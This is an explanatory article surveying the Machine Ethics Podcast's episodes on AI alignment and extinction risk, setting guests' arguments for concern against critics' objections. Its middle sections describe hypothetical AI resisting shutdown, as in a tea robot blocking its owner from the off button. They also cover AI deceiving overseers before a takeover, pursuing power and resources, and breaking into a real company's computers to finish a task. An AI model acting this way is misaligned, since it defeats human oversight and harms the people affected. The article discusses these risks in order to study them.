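# The Machine Ethics Podcast on AI safety, alignment and existential risk

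## The podcast and its episodes on AI risk

The Machine Ethics Podcast is an interview show about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Ben Byford, a designer, teacher and AI ethics consultant in Bristol, England, makes it with occasional collaborators. The first episode, on the testing of automated cars in Britain, came out on 8 March 2016, and the 119th on 1 December 2026. Most episodes cover topics such as privacy, bias, regulation, design and work. In a small share, guests discuss whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, and they have disagreed about how much attention these risks deserve.

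Byford came to the subject from web design. According to the notes for sour.studio's *124* (2025), an episode of another podcast on which he was a guest, he worked freelance from 2009 to 2018, mainly on websites and often as the go-between for developers and their clients. Virgin.com was one of his larger jobs. He has also taught coding and data science, and he makes computer games. According to his biography on the show's website, he began talking about AI ethics and started the podcast in 2015. The first episode appeared some months later, so he probably began planning the show in 2015 and published it the following spring.

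According to the Machine Ethics Podcast's "About" page, Byford made the show to pursue his growing interest in AI and ethics, and it has since expanded to cover technology ethics generally. He wants it to be useful to "the general public and practitioners".

### How an episode runs

A typical episode is one conversation of 40 minutes to an hour. Byford lists the topics, asks listeners for support, and has the guest introduce themselves. Then he usually asks, "What is AI?" He told Dietmar Fischer, a German marketer and podcaster, that he asks because the answers always differ. For Fischer, in Byford and Fischer (2026), *111. Effects of AI with Dietmar Fischer*, AI means the thinking machines of the science fiction he grew up on, such as HAL. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in Byford and Miles (2021), *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, that the term's meaning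 keeps changing. For example, scheduling an airline's flights was called AI until computers could do it reliably. Karin Rudolph, who runs a technology ethics consultancy in Bristol, preferred the term "socio-technical system" in Byford and Rudolph (2024), *84. Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph*, because people's behaviour feeds into the software, and its results then affect how people behave. Byford has made three compilation episodes from guests' answers to this question.

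The podcast also publishes reviews of the year, recordings from conferences, and compilations of what guests fear or look forward to. In the Fischer episode, two podcasters interviewed each other and both published the result.

Listeners and sponsors fund the podcast. Listeners can donate through Patreon, a service for regular payments to artists and broadcasters, and the website has a page for would-be sponsors. Airia, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses, sponsored *109. Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (2026), in which Byford and Barrat discuss extinction. Byford also runs a consultancy, Ethical by Design, which he announced in the notes to a July 2018 episode and which the podcast's home page credits as joint maker of the show. He told Fischer that the podcast is part of the reason he now writes, speaks and gives workshops on AI ethics, so the show presumably brings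 the consultancy some of its work.

### The terms

Most of the podcast is about AI ethics, the study of how people and organisations should build and use AI, which includes bias, privacy, labour and accountability. The show's title refers to machine ethics, the narrower attempt to build machines that can make moral decisions themselves, such as a robot that reasons from a set of duties.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. People often use "alignment" and "machine ethics" interchangeably, which Vishwanath and Slavkovik try to correct in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* They write that machine ethicists take a theory from moral philosophy and try to put it into a machine. Alignment researchers mostly avoid moral theories, since philosophers do not agree on one, and look for ways to make a system follow human wishes. In the most common method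 today, people compare a chatbot's alternative answers, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Vishwanath and Slavkovik add that some alignment research grew out of the fear that AI might threaten humanity, while machine ethics rests more on the hope that a machine could do good.

Several founders of machine ethics have been on the show. Susan and Michael Anderson, whose work helped give the field its name, appeared in 2017, and Wendell Wallach, another of its early authors, appeared in 2024. Marija Slavkovik was a guest in 2019.

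Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Miles explained generality to Byford as a matter of degree. The program Stockfish plays only chess. AlphaZero is a single algorithm that can learn chess, Go or shogi, and MuZero can also learn Atari video games. An AGI would be much more general, and its domain would be the physical world. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In both terms, "intelligence" means competence at tasks. Byford complained to Fischer that people also use the word for consciousness or an inner life, but neither definition requires those.

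A large language model (LLM) is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and had barely reached the public when the show's first alignment episodes came out.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named machine intelligence as a possible source, alongside nuclear war and nanotechnology. A catastrophic risk is one of very large harm that humanity would survive. David Thorstad illustrates the difference on the Oxford Uehiro blog's *existential risk* page with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A war that killed 99% of people would be worse than anything in history, but the survivors could probably rebuild civilisation, whereas a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to rebuild it. Rudolph's examples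 of catastrophe on the podcast, a failure of the energy supply and a cyberattack that empties the banks, were less severe.

"AI safety" is the loosest of these terms, and Miles warned Byford that people in the field do not agree on how to use it. He uses it very broadly, to cover privacy and fairness as well as the behaviour of future machines far more capable than people. He compared it with nuclear safety, which covers a laboratory worker's exposure to radiation as well as meltdowns, waste and the spread of weapons. He divided the field by whether a problem is near-term or long-term and whether it involves accident or misuse. For example, a self-driving car crash is a near-term accident, and a company's abuse of personal data is near-term misuse. His own interest is in long-term accidents, where someone builds an AGI that pursues the wrong thing.

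### How much of the show concerns these risks

Byford's website sorts episodes into playlists, and an episode can be in more than one. On 5 January 2026, the podcast's *Playlists* page listed 33, none with "safety" or "alignment" in its name. The "Existential risk" playlist had 6 of the 106 episodes published by then (numbers 2, 40, 60, 79, 80 and 84). Philosophy had 30, business 18, legislation 13 and science fiction 6.

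By 22 May 2026, the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlist* page for existential risk had grown to eight episodes, or 7% of the 111 then published, with the addition of episodes 109 and 111 from that spring. The site also tags episodes, and in September 2025 only episodes 40 and 51 had the "Alignment" tag. By July 2026, the *Pages tagged* listing also included episode 104, with the morality researcher Oliver Bridge.

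These counts are only a rough guide because the site files episodes haphazardly. The interview with Miles is the show's plainest introduction to the dangers of AGI, but it is filed under AGI, intelligence and consciousness rather than existential risk. One of its tags is misspelled "AI safty". Episode 80 is in the existential-risk playlist, although its notes list making and curating art with AI, unions for creative workers, and games. The notes to episode 109 name the alignment problem as a topic, but the episode has no "Alignment" tag.

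A broader count includes the eight episodes on existential risk, the three in the Machine Ethics Podcast's AGI playlist and the three tagged "Alignment". Without duplicates, that makes twelve, or about a tenth of the show's episodes by the summer of 2026. This count still misses some relevant episodes that the site files under other categories. Wallach's episode, for example, covers scepticism about AGI among other topics, but is filed under philosophy and machine ethics. The table therefore selects episodes by content as well as by category. It leaves out episode 80 and episode 79, the latter an interview with the futurist Roger Spitz about decision-making under uncertainty.

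| No. | Date | Guest | Occupation at the time | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 March 2016 | Calum Chace | Author of fiction and non-fiction about AI | No |
| 40 | 11 March 2020 | Rohin Shah | Doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, working on alignment | No |
| 51 | 13 January 2021 | Robert Miles | Science communicator on AI safety | Yes |
| 60 | 25 August 2021 | Madhulika Srikumar | Programme lead at Partnership on AI, a non-profit; lawyer by training | No |
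| 84 | 2 January 2024 | Karin Rudolph | Founder of a technology ethics consultancy | Yes |
| 90 | 3 July 2024 | Wendell Wallach | Ethicist and early author on machine ethics | Yes |
| 104 | 29 October 2025 | Oliver Bridge | Researcher and educator in morality studies | Yes |
| 109 | 3 March 2026 | James Barrat | Documentary filmmaker and author | No |
| 111 | 14 April 2026 | Dietmar Fischer | Digital marketer and podcaster; economist by training | Yes |
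| 112 | 8 June 2026 | Rebecca Raper | Robotics lecturer at Cranfield University | Yes |
| 118 | 20 October 2026 | David Gerard | Writer of the newsletter *Pivot to AI* | Not stated |

Ben Gilburt, a writer and speaker on the future of technology, conducted the interview in Gilburt and Shah (2020), *40. AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, instead of Byford. Shah is the only guest in the table whose main job was technical research on alignment. Chace and Barrat write about superintelligence for general readers, Miles explains other people's research, and most of the rest work in ethics, policy or business.

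The gaps in the last column make it harder to find out what guests said. At the end of August 2026, the Machine Ethics Podcast's episode list marked 50 of 115 episodes as having a transcript. The episodes with Chace, Shah and Barrat, three of the guests closest to the subject of dangerous AI, have none. For these, the site offers only the audio and a line or two of topics. The notes to episode 2, for example, mention "the possibilities of 'friendly' AI", which shows that Chace and Byford discussed the idea but not what either thought of it.

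The transcripts vary in quality. The one for Miles has speaker names and reads cleanly. Episode 84 was recorded in a coffee shop, and Byford transcribed it with DeepGram, an automatic transcription service. That transcript misspells the name of the computer scientist Stuart Russell as "Stio Russell" and at one point says AI leads to "human extension", apparently an error for "human extinction". It also has no speaker names, so often only the context shows whether Byford or Rudolph is talking.

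The website shows a count of plays and downloads for each episode. In June and July 2026, the count was 563 for episode 40, 662 for episode 51, 377 for episode 84 and 239 for episode 109. Episode 111 had 230 at the end of August, and Byford and Raper (2026), *112. Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper*, had 229 in late October. Byford and Chace (2016), *2. AI future scenarios with Calum Chace*, had far more, at 3,327, but it had been online for ten years by then and so had longer to collect plays.

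A fairer comparison is with neighbouring episodes, which drew about as many plays on the website as the hour with Barrat on extinction. *108. Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), on whether a machine can be a moral agent, had 277 plays by August, and *105. The AI Bubble with Tim El-Sheikh* (Byford and El-Sheikh, 2025) had 249 in July. The website figures also leave out people who listen through podcast apps, probably a large part of the audience. Castbox, one of the smaller apps, showed 335 subscribers and 1,942 plays for the show in March 2026.

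## The case for taking loss of control seriously

The podcast's main guests on losing control of AI are Calum Chace (2016), Rohin Shah (2020), Robert Miles (2021) and James Barrat (2026). Put together, their case has four steps:

1. People give an AI system a goal that differs from what they really want.
2. The system is general enough to act on the whole world, including the people who might correct it.
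3. Whatever its goal, the system does better by staying switched on and gaining resources.
4. AI improves AI, until the system is too capable for people to stop.

Barrat relies on all of this and puts most weight on AI improving AI. Miles makes the case without that step, arguing that a wrong goal is dangerous as soon as the system is general and more capable than people. Shah agrees that goals can go wrong, but he doubts that AI systems will pursue power as single-mindedly as the argument assumes, and he expects people to have time to correct them. Chace writes mostly about what might happen once superintelligence exists.

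Only Miles's episode has a transcript, so the best guide to the other three guests' views is what they have said and written elsewhere. They may have put things differently on the podcast.

### The specification problem

In Byford and Miles, Miles describes an agent as anything that has a goal and chooses its actions to further that goal. A thermostat is a very simple agent that turns on the air conditioning if someone overheats the room. A chess program is a more useful example, with checkmate as its goal and moves as its actions. An agent can have a goal in this sense without having feelings, though other guests object that AI wants nothing.

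The specification problem, in Miles's words, is that "the thing you said is not the thing you meant". This can happen with quite ordinary software, such as the recommendation algorithms that Shah discussed in Gilburt and Shah. Suppose the owners of a video site want to please their viewers. They can't easily measure pleasure, so they reward their recommendation system for minutes watched. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

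| Video | Minutes watched | How viewers feel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Pleased |
| B | 14 | Regretful |

The system picks B because 14 is more than 10. It is working as its owners built it to. The viewers' regret doesn't affect the choice because it isn't part of the score.

The owners might then survey viewers, adding *w* points to a video's score if people are pleased and subtracting *w* if they regret watching. A then scores 10 + *w* and B scores 14 − *w*, so with *w* at 1 the system still picks B, by 13 to 11. It picks A if *w* is above 2, but it will then also favour any video that gets people to tick "pleased", even if it did them no good. Miles connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. His own example is happiness. Perhaps someone could define it precisely enough for a machine to maximise, but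 the happiest possible people might be the ones on a heroin drip.

In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg four months after his talk with Byford, Miles discussed the problem with trying to list everything that matters. He imagined a business owner who tells an AI system to maximise the balance of a bank account. There is nearly always something else the system could sacrifice for a little more money. If the owner adds protection for the twenty things that matter most, the system could still sacrifice the twenty-first.

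Most researchers have therefore given up on writing the goal down in advance and look for ways to have the system learn it. Shah surveyed these methods in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk from about the time of his episode. In one approach, the "assistance game", the system starts out unsure what its user wants and treats the user's behaviour as evidence. This gives it a reason to ask questions, and also to let the user switch it off, since a user who reaches for the switch is probably unhappy with its work. Miles told Byford that such approaches were much more promising than fixing the goal at the start.

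They also have problems. Shah said that the system needs an enormous amount of computation and a good model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Miles gave the example of someone who flies off a bicycle and lands on their face, where an observer has to work out whether the person meant to do it. Byford pointed out that people can also want things that hurt others, which has led some guests to propose machines with their own morals.

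Human supervisors can also miss what a system has done. In Shah's example, someone asks an AI system for a new novel, and it stitches together passages from five books in a library. The result reads well, so the supervisor approves it. To catch the plagiarism, the supervisor would have to search the whole library, which would take far more work than producing the book did.

A system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. Shah, who by then worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, described an example in Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). Researchers trained a system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the character still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, but ran to the far right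 and stayed there. The system had learned to go right, even though the reward had always been for the coin. Shah calls this a failure of "inner alignment", whereas a badly chosen reward is a failure of "outer alignment". He didn't think the experiment showed that a system might learn just any goal, because an expert could probably have predicted the result.

In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his 2025 book, Barrat warns that a superintelligence asked to eliminate cancer could do so by eliminating people. That example is less convincing than it used to be, since today's chatbots plainly understand that someone who asks for a cure wants the patients to live. But inner alignment still matters, because a system can understand a request and still act on a different goal it picked up in training.

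### Generality

The owners of the video site can fix their mistake by switching the system off and changing its reward. Miles thinks this stops working when a system is general enough. He told Byford that one can think of a general AI as a narrow AI "whose domain of mastery is physical reality".

He illustrated the consequence to Greenberg with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo plays far better than any person, but it can only beat people at Go. Its opponent can always pull the plug, because the plug isn't on the board. For a general system, the plug and the person reaching for it are both on the board, so the system can plan around an attempt to switch it off as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's move.

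Byford suggested predicting tomorrow's weather as a goal that might be harmless. Miles replied that a narrow system can do that very well, but that giving the job to an AGI would probably be "apocalyptic". More sensors mean better forecasts, so an AGI with that goal would treat any ground without sensors as wasted. People are also hard to predict, so a system meant to forecast accurately over the long term would benefit from making the world more predictable, which would be bad for the people in it. Miles conceded that a system meant only to forecast the next day's weather might be safe.

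Miles said the reason to build such general AI is that many valuable jobs require it. An AI that runs a company has to understand all kinds of information and predict how people will behave, and he thought it would be difficult to train one without also giving it most other human abilities. He speculated that beyond some threshold, the easiest way to build a machine that can do almost anything may be to build one that can do everything.

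None of this requires consciousness, according to Miles. The system he has in mind uses a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action, scores those results, and takes the action with the highest score. He would prefer AI systems not to be conscious if there is a choice, because it might be wrong to switch off a faulty system that was conscious.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous. It describes actual AI less well, as Miles acknowledged to Greenberg. He said no real system behaves like a perfect maximiser, although people often use that simplification when they think about AI. He argued that the closer a real system comes to being one, the more the problems of a perfect maximiser will appear.

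### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with almost any other aim, so nobody has to program it in. The notes to Byford and Barrat list "AI basic drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's name for such goals, as a topic. Staying switched on is the standard example, and gaining resources is another.

Miles explained this to Greenberg with the example of a robot whose only goal is to bring its owner a cup of tea. The owner forgot to mention a vase on a narrow plinth in the robot's path. As the robot is about to knock the vase over, the owner rushes for the off button. If the robot can predict what the button does, it will predict that pressing it means no tea, so blocking the owner scores higher than stopping.

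A cleverer robot would be worse, because it would go around the vase while the owner could reach the button and take the direct route once the owner couldn't. Until then, the owner would see only good behaviour.

Greenberg asked whether a more modest goal would solve the problem. Suppose the system values money only up to a million dollars, and anything above that counts for nothing. Miles answered that the system can never be completely sure it has reached the million. To see why this matters, take some illustrative numbers, and assume that a plan which fails earns nothing:

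- A plan with a 99% chance of success has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- A plan with a 99.9% chance has an expected value of 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000.

The system picks the second plan, even if the extra certainty comes from piling up billions of dollars as a safety margin or building machines to check the balance repeatedly. The cap limits how much money counts without limiting how far the system will go to be sure of getting it.

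Shah has doubts about this part of the argument. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he said that most of the classic arguments imagine an AI system as two separate parts, a goal and a general intelligence that will serve any goal it is given. He thought that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, look more like a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to earn reward during training. People are similar. They seek power and safety to some extent, but they change their goals fairly often, and other people can talk them out of things.

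Shah said this mostly made him less confident in the arguments for danger, and didn't give him an argument for safety. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that the comparison with people can also support the worry. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, but humans invented condoms and changed the whole planet in pursuit of other things. Training might likewise produce AI systems that have huge effects on the world while pursuing goals that nobody intended.

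Shah and Miles also expect different things from deception. Shah told AI Impacts that if an AI system with its own goals ever causes extinction, it will almost certainly have deceived people first, since otherwise they would turn it off. But he would be very surprised if the first serious deception were the fatal one. He expected earlier systems to try to deceive people and fail, and people to notice and investigate. In Miles's tea robot example, there is no such warning. Shah admitted he had no particular argument to rule that out.

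### The intelligence explosion

Barrat credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good reasoned that a machine as clever as a person might be able to make itself cleverer. The improved machine would be even better at improving itself, and its intelligence could far exceed ours faster than anyone could keep up. Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has three chapters on this idea and one on the alignment problem.

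How fast this would go depends on whether the machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose each new version is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes a year to build. If each version also takes half as long as the one before, the tenth arrives within two years and is about a thousand times as capable as the original. If every version takes a year, the same progress takes ten years. These numbers are made up too, but they show that the same feedback loop can leave people a lot of time to react or almost none.

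For Shah, the most important question was whether AI would improve gradually or suddenly. He said he expected "gradual" progress, though not necessarily slow progress. He pictured AI going from twice human ability to three times and then four, with chances to find and fix problems along the way. The frightening alternative was a system that goes from below human level to far above it within a week. In that case, he said, "we're doomed", and he put the chance of disaster at roughly 70%.

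Gradual progress helps only if people use the time well. Shah said several people would disagree with him here, because they expect developers to patch the visible symptoms of a problem and release the system again. He pointed out that a lot of research on fairness followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. This is limited comfort, because he acknowledged that companies kept using the systems in the meantime. He thought that was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the unfairness, but it would be the wrong one for a fault that could kill everyone.

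Miles thought it fairly likely that a single AI system would get so far ahead that the others hardly mattered, though he called this "by no means certain". Shah would have been surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owners anything like that advantage.

Miles and Shah also disagree about competition. Miles told Byford that a safe method is of little use if it takes twice as much computing power as an unsafe one, because somebody else may build the unsafe version first. Shah was less worried, because extinction would be as bad for the developers as for everyone else, which gives even rivals a reason to be careful. But a company that wrongly believes its system is safe will see no need to slow down.

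Chace is harder to place. He accepts that machines may overtake people, and treats catastrophe as one of several possible outcomes. In Byford and Chace, he discussed "friendly" AI, an older name for superintelligence that is good for people. In *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*, an interview on Singularity Weblog, the host recalled Chace's earlier message that AI "could be the best or the worst thing". Chace and the futurist David Wood later sorted the possible outcomes into cease, control, catastrophe and consent in Chace and Wood (2023), *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*. According to the notes for another interview, on the podcast host Podbean, he thinks superintelligence is closer than people realise but finds the effect on jobs more pressing.

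### How likely the guests think disaster is

Of the four, only Shah offers detailed estimates, which he gave in the 2019 and 2021 interviews. Some of them depend on the work of longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future and who have funded or done much of the research on AI risk.

| Situation | Shah's estimate of extinction or "doom" | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermists do no further work on the problem | About 10% | 2019 and 2021 |
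| Longtermists continue their work | About 5% | 2021 |
| AI goes from below human level to far above it in a week | About 70%, perhaps more | 2019 |
| Nobody at all tries to prevent it, and developers release systems that are obviously harmful | Anywhere from 33% to 70% | 2021 |

The two lower figures from 2021 imply that longtermists' work could halve the risk. Both figures cover only AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend, and leave out dangers such as terrorists using AI. Shah didn't put much trust in any of the numbers. He said he was repeating old answers, and called the ways people come up with such probabilities "utterly arbitrary".

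Barrat is much more alarmed. According to a review of his book *The Intelligence Explosion* in Kirkus Reviews, he and the experts he cites think the race to build AGI will probably end in catastrophe. A Publishers Weekly review reports his claim that a superintelligence might be "a million times more intelligent" than people and would probably take steps to destroy them. Shah firmly disagreed with anyone who claims to know that AI will kill everybody if people do nothing.

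Miles gave Byford no percentage, but said that in the next century "we win, or we blow it completely". He wants people to build AGI eventually, because he thinks a safe one could solve problems such as climate change and poverty. He would probably be working on climate change if he didn't know what he knows about AI.

Still, Shah and Miles have much the same reason for concern, and it doesn't require a high estimate. Shah compared AGI to a pan on a lit stove. The pan might be cool, since someone could have put it there a few seconds ago, but you would want a good reason to think so before you touched it. In 2021 he saw no such reason to think that AGI would be safe. Miles told Greenberg that nobody had a convincing technical account of why current methods would produce systems that reliably do what people want. This claim is more modest than Barrat's and easier to defend. It supports doing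 the research but doesn't settle how much of the world's attention the problem deserves.

### The size of the field

Miles agreed with Byford that too few people were working on alignment. He said that a typical computer vision researcher is the world expert on one small adjustment to one kind of algorithm, while a single alignment researcher might have a huge area to cover. Some approaches had about two people working on them, the person who came up with the idea and someone with an interesting criticism of it. Miles expected that to change within five or ten years, since there was easily enough work for a full field.

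In a passing remark in November 2021, Shah put the total at "a few hundred researchers at most". The field has very probably grown since.

The field's small size matters less if companies will solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. Shah thought they would solve part of it. For example, he expected them to train AI systems on human preferences, because customers want products that do what they ask. He was less sure that companies would look for hidden failures that do no harm until much later, unless they had teams whose job was to find them.

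## The case against making extinction risk a priority

Other people on the podcast resist this argument for different reasons. Karin Rudolph thinks AI has more urgent problems. She, Byford and the newsletter writer David Gerard are uneasy about the ideology behind some of the warnings. Byford says AI doesn't want anything. Wendell Wallach doubts that machines will surpass people at everything, and worries more about the companies that control AI now.

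### More urgent problems

In Byford and Rudolph, recorded on 29 December 2023, Rudolph disagreed with those who treat extinction as a "forbidden topic", but said it should not inform public policy or be the main priority. She distinguished it from catastrophic risk, which she wanted people to take into account now.

She gave two examples of what could happen in the next 20 to 50 years, and said humanity would survive both. In the first, people connect AI to the whole energy supply, it behaves in a way nobody anticipated, and they lose access to critical infrastructure. In the second, a cyberattack brings down financial services, customers find their money gone, and no authority has safeguards in place to restore it.

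One of Rudolph's reasons for ranking extinction lower was that longtermists think about the next 5,000 years or more, which nobody can predict. This confuses how far ahead longtermists care about with how soon they expect the danger. Miles, for example, was talking about the next hundred years. The catastrophes she worries about could also be decades away.

The case for worrying doesn't depend on future generations either. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing everyone means, on average, 80 million deaths. The 1% is only an illustration, and is well below Shah's estimates of 5% to 10%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million gets 8,000 deaths instead, and could reasonably decide that other problems come first. So the priority given to extinction risk should depend heavily on how likely extinction is, which Rudolph didn't discuss.

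Her distinction between catastrophe and extinction is also less firm than it looks, because both can have the same cause. In the energy example, if the AI system fails and stops, engineers can disconnect it and restore the power, though many people might die first. If the system keeps running and interferes with the repair, the same failure could become far worse. Either way, people have relied on a system they can't predict for something vital. A government that made companies test such systems and keep a manual override would reduce both risks.

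The distinction holds up better for the banks. Empty accounts alone seem unlikely to kill everyone, although a society in that state would cope badly with another crisis. Most catastrophes probably wouldn't lead to extinction. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, and one catastrophe in a hundred led to extinction, the chance of extinction by that route would be 0.1%. Rudolph could accept that a catastrophe can lead to extinction and still want to spend most of the money on preventing blackouts.

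Her view of policy is harder to defend. She welcomed the public warnings of 2023 partly because they put pressure on governments to regulate AI, and some of those warnings were about extinction. Perhaps she meant only that fear of extinction shouldn't decide what the rules contain.

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) puts the same objection more harshly, calling the focus on hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". According to the essay, a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. One of its examples is Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy co-founder of AI safety centres, but it gives thin evidence that he has been dismissive about climate change, saying only that this is "widely believed". The philosopher David Thorstad is milder in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*,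 where he said he wants people to spend more time and money on today's pressing problems.

Ben Garfinkel shares some of the critics' doubts but gives a good reply to their case. In Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he questions the idea that human preferences are too subtle for machines to learn, since engineers already train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces and flying helicopters. He still rates work on AI safety and governance well above most other causes, because it could plausibly help, few people do it, and no other way of improving the long-term future is certain to work.

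Garfinkel's advice is for someone choosing what to work on, whereas Rudolph was talking about public policy. Both could be right, because a few hundred more researchers might do a lot of good on a neglected problem even if ministers should spend most of their time on other things. The argument that the problem is neglected also gets weaker as the field grows.

### TESCREAL

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they see as closely connected. They published a paper on it in 2024.

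| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind |
| Extropianism | An early and very optimistic form of transhumanism, with hopes of much longer lives and endless progress |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence will transform the world, and people should help that go well |
| Cosmism | Humans and their machines should spread through space |
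| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better (the name here means a modern, largely online community) |
| Effective altruism | People should use their money and skills to do the most good they can |
| Longtermism | The distant future has great moral weight |

In the podcast interview *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres*, Gebru and Torres trace talk of AI ending humanity to the movements they call TESCREAL. They also connect these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. If they are right, the warnings come with a view of which people and futures matter most.

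Rudolph brought up TESCREAL with Byford, an acronym for a group of ideologies that includes longtermism and effective altruism. She found longtermism almost religious in its hope of transcending mortal bodies and travelling the cosmos. She also thought that effective altruism, when combined with the other ideologies, starts to rank people, so that a billionaire might count for more than she or Byford would.

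Byford's objection was narrower. He appears to be the one who said that the separate ideas weren't a problem "in isolation", because they were just ways of thinking about where to put money and effort. He objected to people combining them into an almost religious vision that they are sure is correct. He mentioned Gebru's criticism that this vision was driving investment, and said it shouldn't drive policy when there is so much to do now.

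Rudolph's complaint about tiers doesn't fit effective altruism very well. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* explains that the movement became known for evidence-based charities that serve the world's poor. The complaint better fits the view of Elon Musk, who, according to the Schneier on Security essay, wants people of the "greatest culture and intelligence" to have more children in the name of longtermism. But Musk's views are poor evidence of what most people who worry about AI believe.

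Techdirt makes a different complaint, that effective altruism used global poverty to attract people and then moved them on to "AI doomerism". Donors have a fair grievance if they gave money for poverty relief and it went to AI risk instead. But if someone sets out to do the most good and comes to believe that AI could kill everyone, their principles require them to change causes. Whether they were right to change depends on whether the belief is true.

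The same goes for the whole TESCREAL argument, since where an idea came from can't show that it is false. Even if everyone who worried about AI were a transhumanist hoping to live forever, Miles's tea robot would still get a higher score by stopping its owner from reaching the off button.

Much of the case for giving extinction priority is judgement, and even Shah put little trust in his own estimates. There is little to check such estimates against, so if the people who produce and fund them have similar beliefs and spend time with one another, that can be a reason to distrust their judgement. This is the most useful part of the TESCREAL critique, and it's a reason to get estimates from a wider range of people.

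The acronym also makes the people it covers sound more united than they are. Garfinkel made his criticisms while at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded and that did much of the early research on existential risk. Rudolph mentioned a rumour that effective altruists had fallen out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because they thought he was reckless about the risks.

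David Gerard, a long-standing critic of rationalism and effective altruism, seems to be the podcast guest most hostile to this way of thinking. The Machine Ethics Podcast's notes to episode 118, from October 2026, list "the cult of AI and effective altruism" and "AI doomers" among the topics, along with cryptocurrency enthusiasts and bubble economics. Stilgherrian's *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* introduces him as patiently waiting for the AI bubble to burst. In another interview, he and Stilgherrian discussed why the AI utopia won't happen and the cultural context of the idea of a robot uprising. Gerard probably regards the promises and the warnings about AI as parts of the same hype.

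Investors can overpay for a technology that still changes the world, so although there may well be an AI bubble, we can infer little from it about the danger. Dietmar Fischer pointed out to Byford that Amazon still exists even though the dot-com bubble burst.

### Whether AI wants anything

In Byford and Fischer, Byford said that a chatbot has "no skin in the game", that it doesn't care about its users or want to be their friend, and that "it doesn't want for anything". Fischer replied that companies program chatbots to seem to want to be your friend because the companies want you to keep talking.

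Byford's point is a useful warning for people who form relationships with chatbots, which was the subject of the discussion, but it isn't a reason to feel safe. An AI system can pursue an instrumental goal without desiring anything. Miles's tea robot, for example, has no feelings about the tea. Some philosophers doubt that AI systems will seek power in this way. Thorstad, for instance, has a working paper called *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which Into AI Safety lists among his work. But that dispute is about how AI systems will behave, not whether they have feelings.

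Suppose an AI system in a cybersecurity exercise breaks into a real company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish its task. The company suffers the same harm whether or not the system wanted anything.

Byford doesn't find the lack of desires reassuring either. When Fischer asked whether AI might wipe out or control humanity, Byford answered "possibly". He thought people could quite easily let AI hurt them by giving it too much access. For example, AI systems given access to email had been emailing people. He thought such a system doesn't know what it is doing and just does the kind of thing it has seen in its data. He was more worried about job losses and criminals using AI.

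Fischer is more frightened than Byford. He told Byford that on bad days he thinks humans could be obsolete in three to five years, which could lead to mass unemployment, rule by AI or even extinction. He also gave an example of how machines could be dangerous without being intelligent, taken from a book whose author he was about to interview. In the book, an error makes tiny robots mining the Moon produce more and more copies of themselves. Nobody can fix the error, and the robots could end up destroying the Moon.

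Byford said people trust chatbots too much because they expected AI to be like *Star Trek*'s logical Spock and got the impulsive Captain Kirk instead. Fischer answered that an AI like Spock would be good at killing humanity if it decided to, whereas one like Kirk would make many mistakes and give people a chance to survive. If so, the unreliability of today's AI gives people some protection, which they will lose as the systems improve.

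### Doubts about AGI and worries about power

Wallach called himself "a bit of a friendly skeptic" in Byford and Wallach (2024), *90. An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach*. He doubts that machines will far exceed people in every kind of thinking, though he accepts that they probably already do in some.

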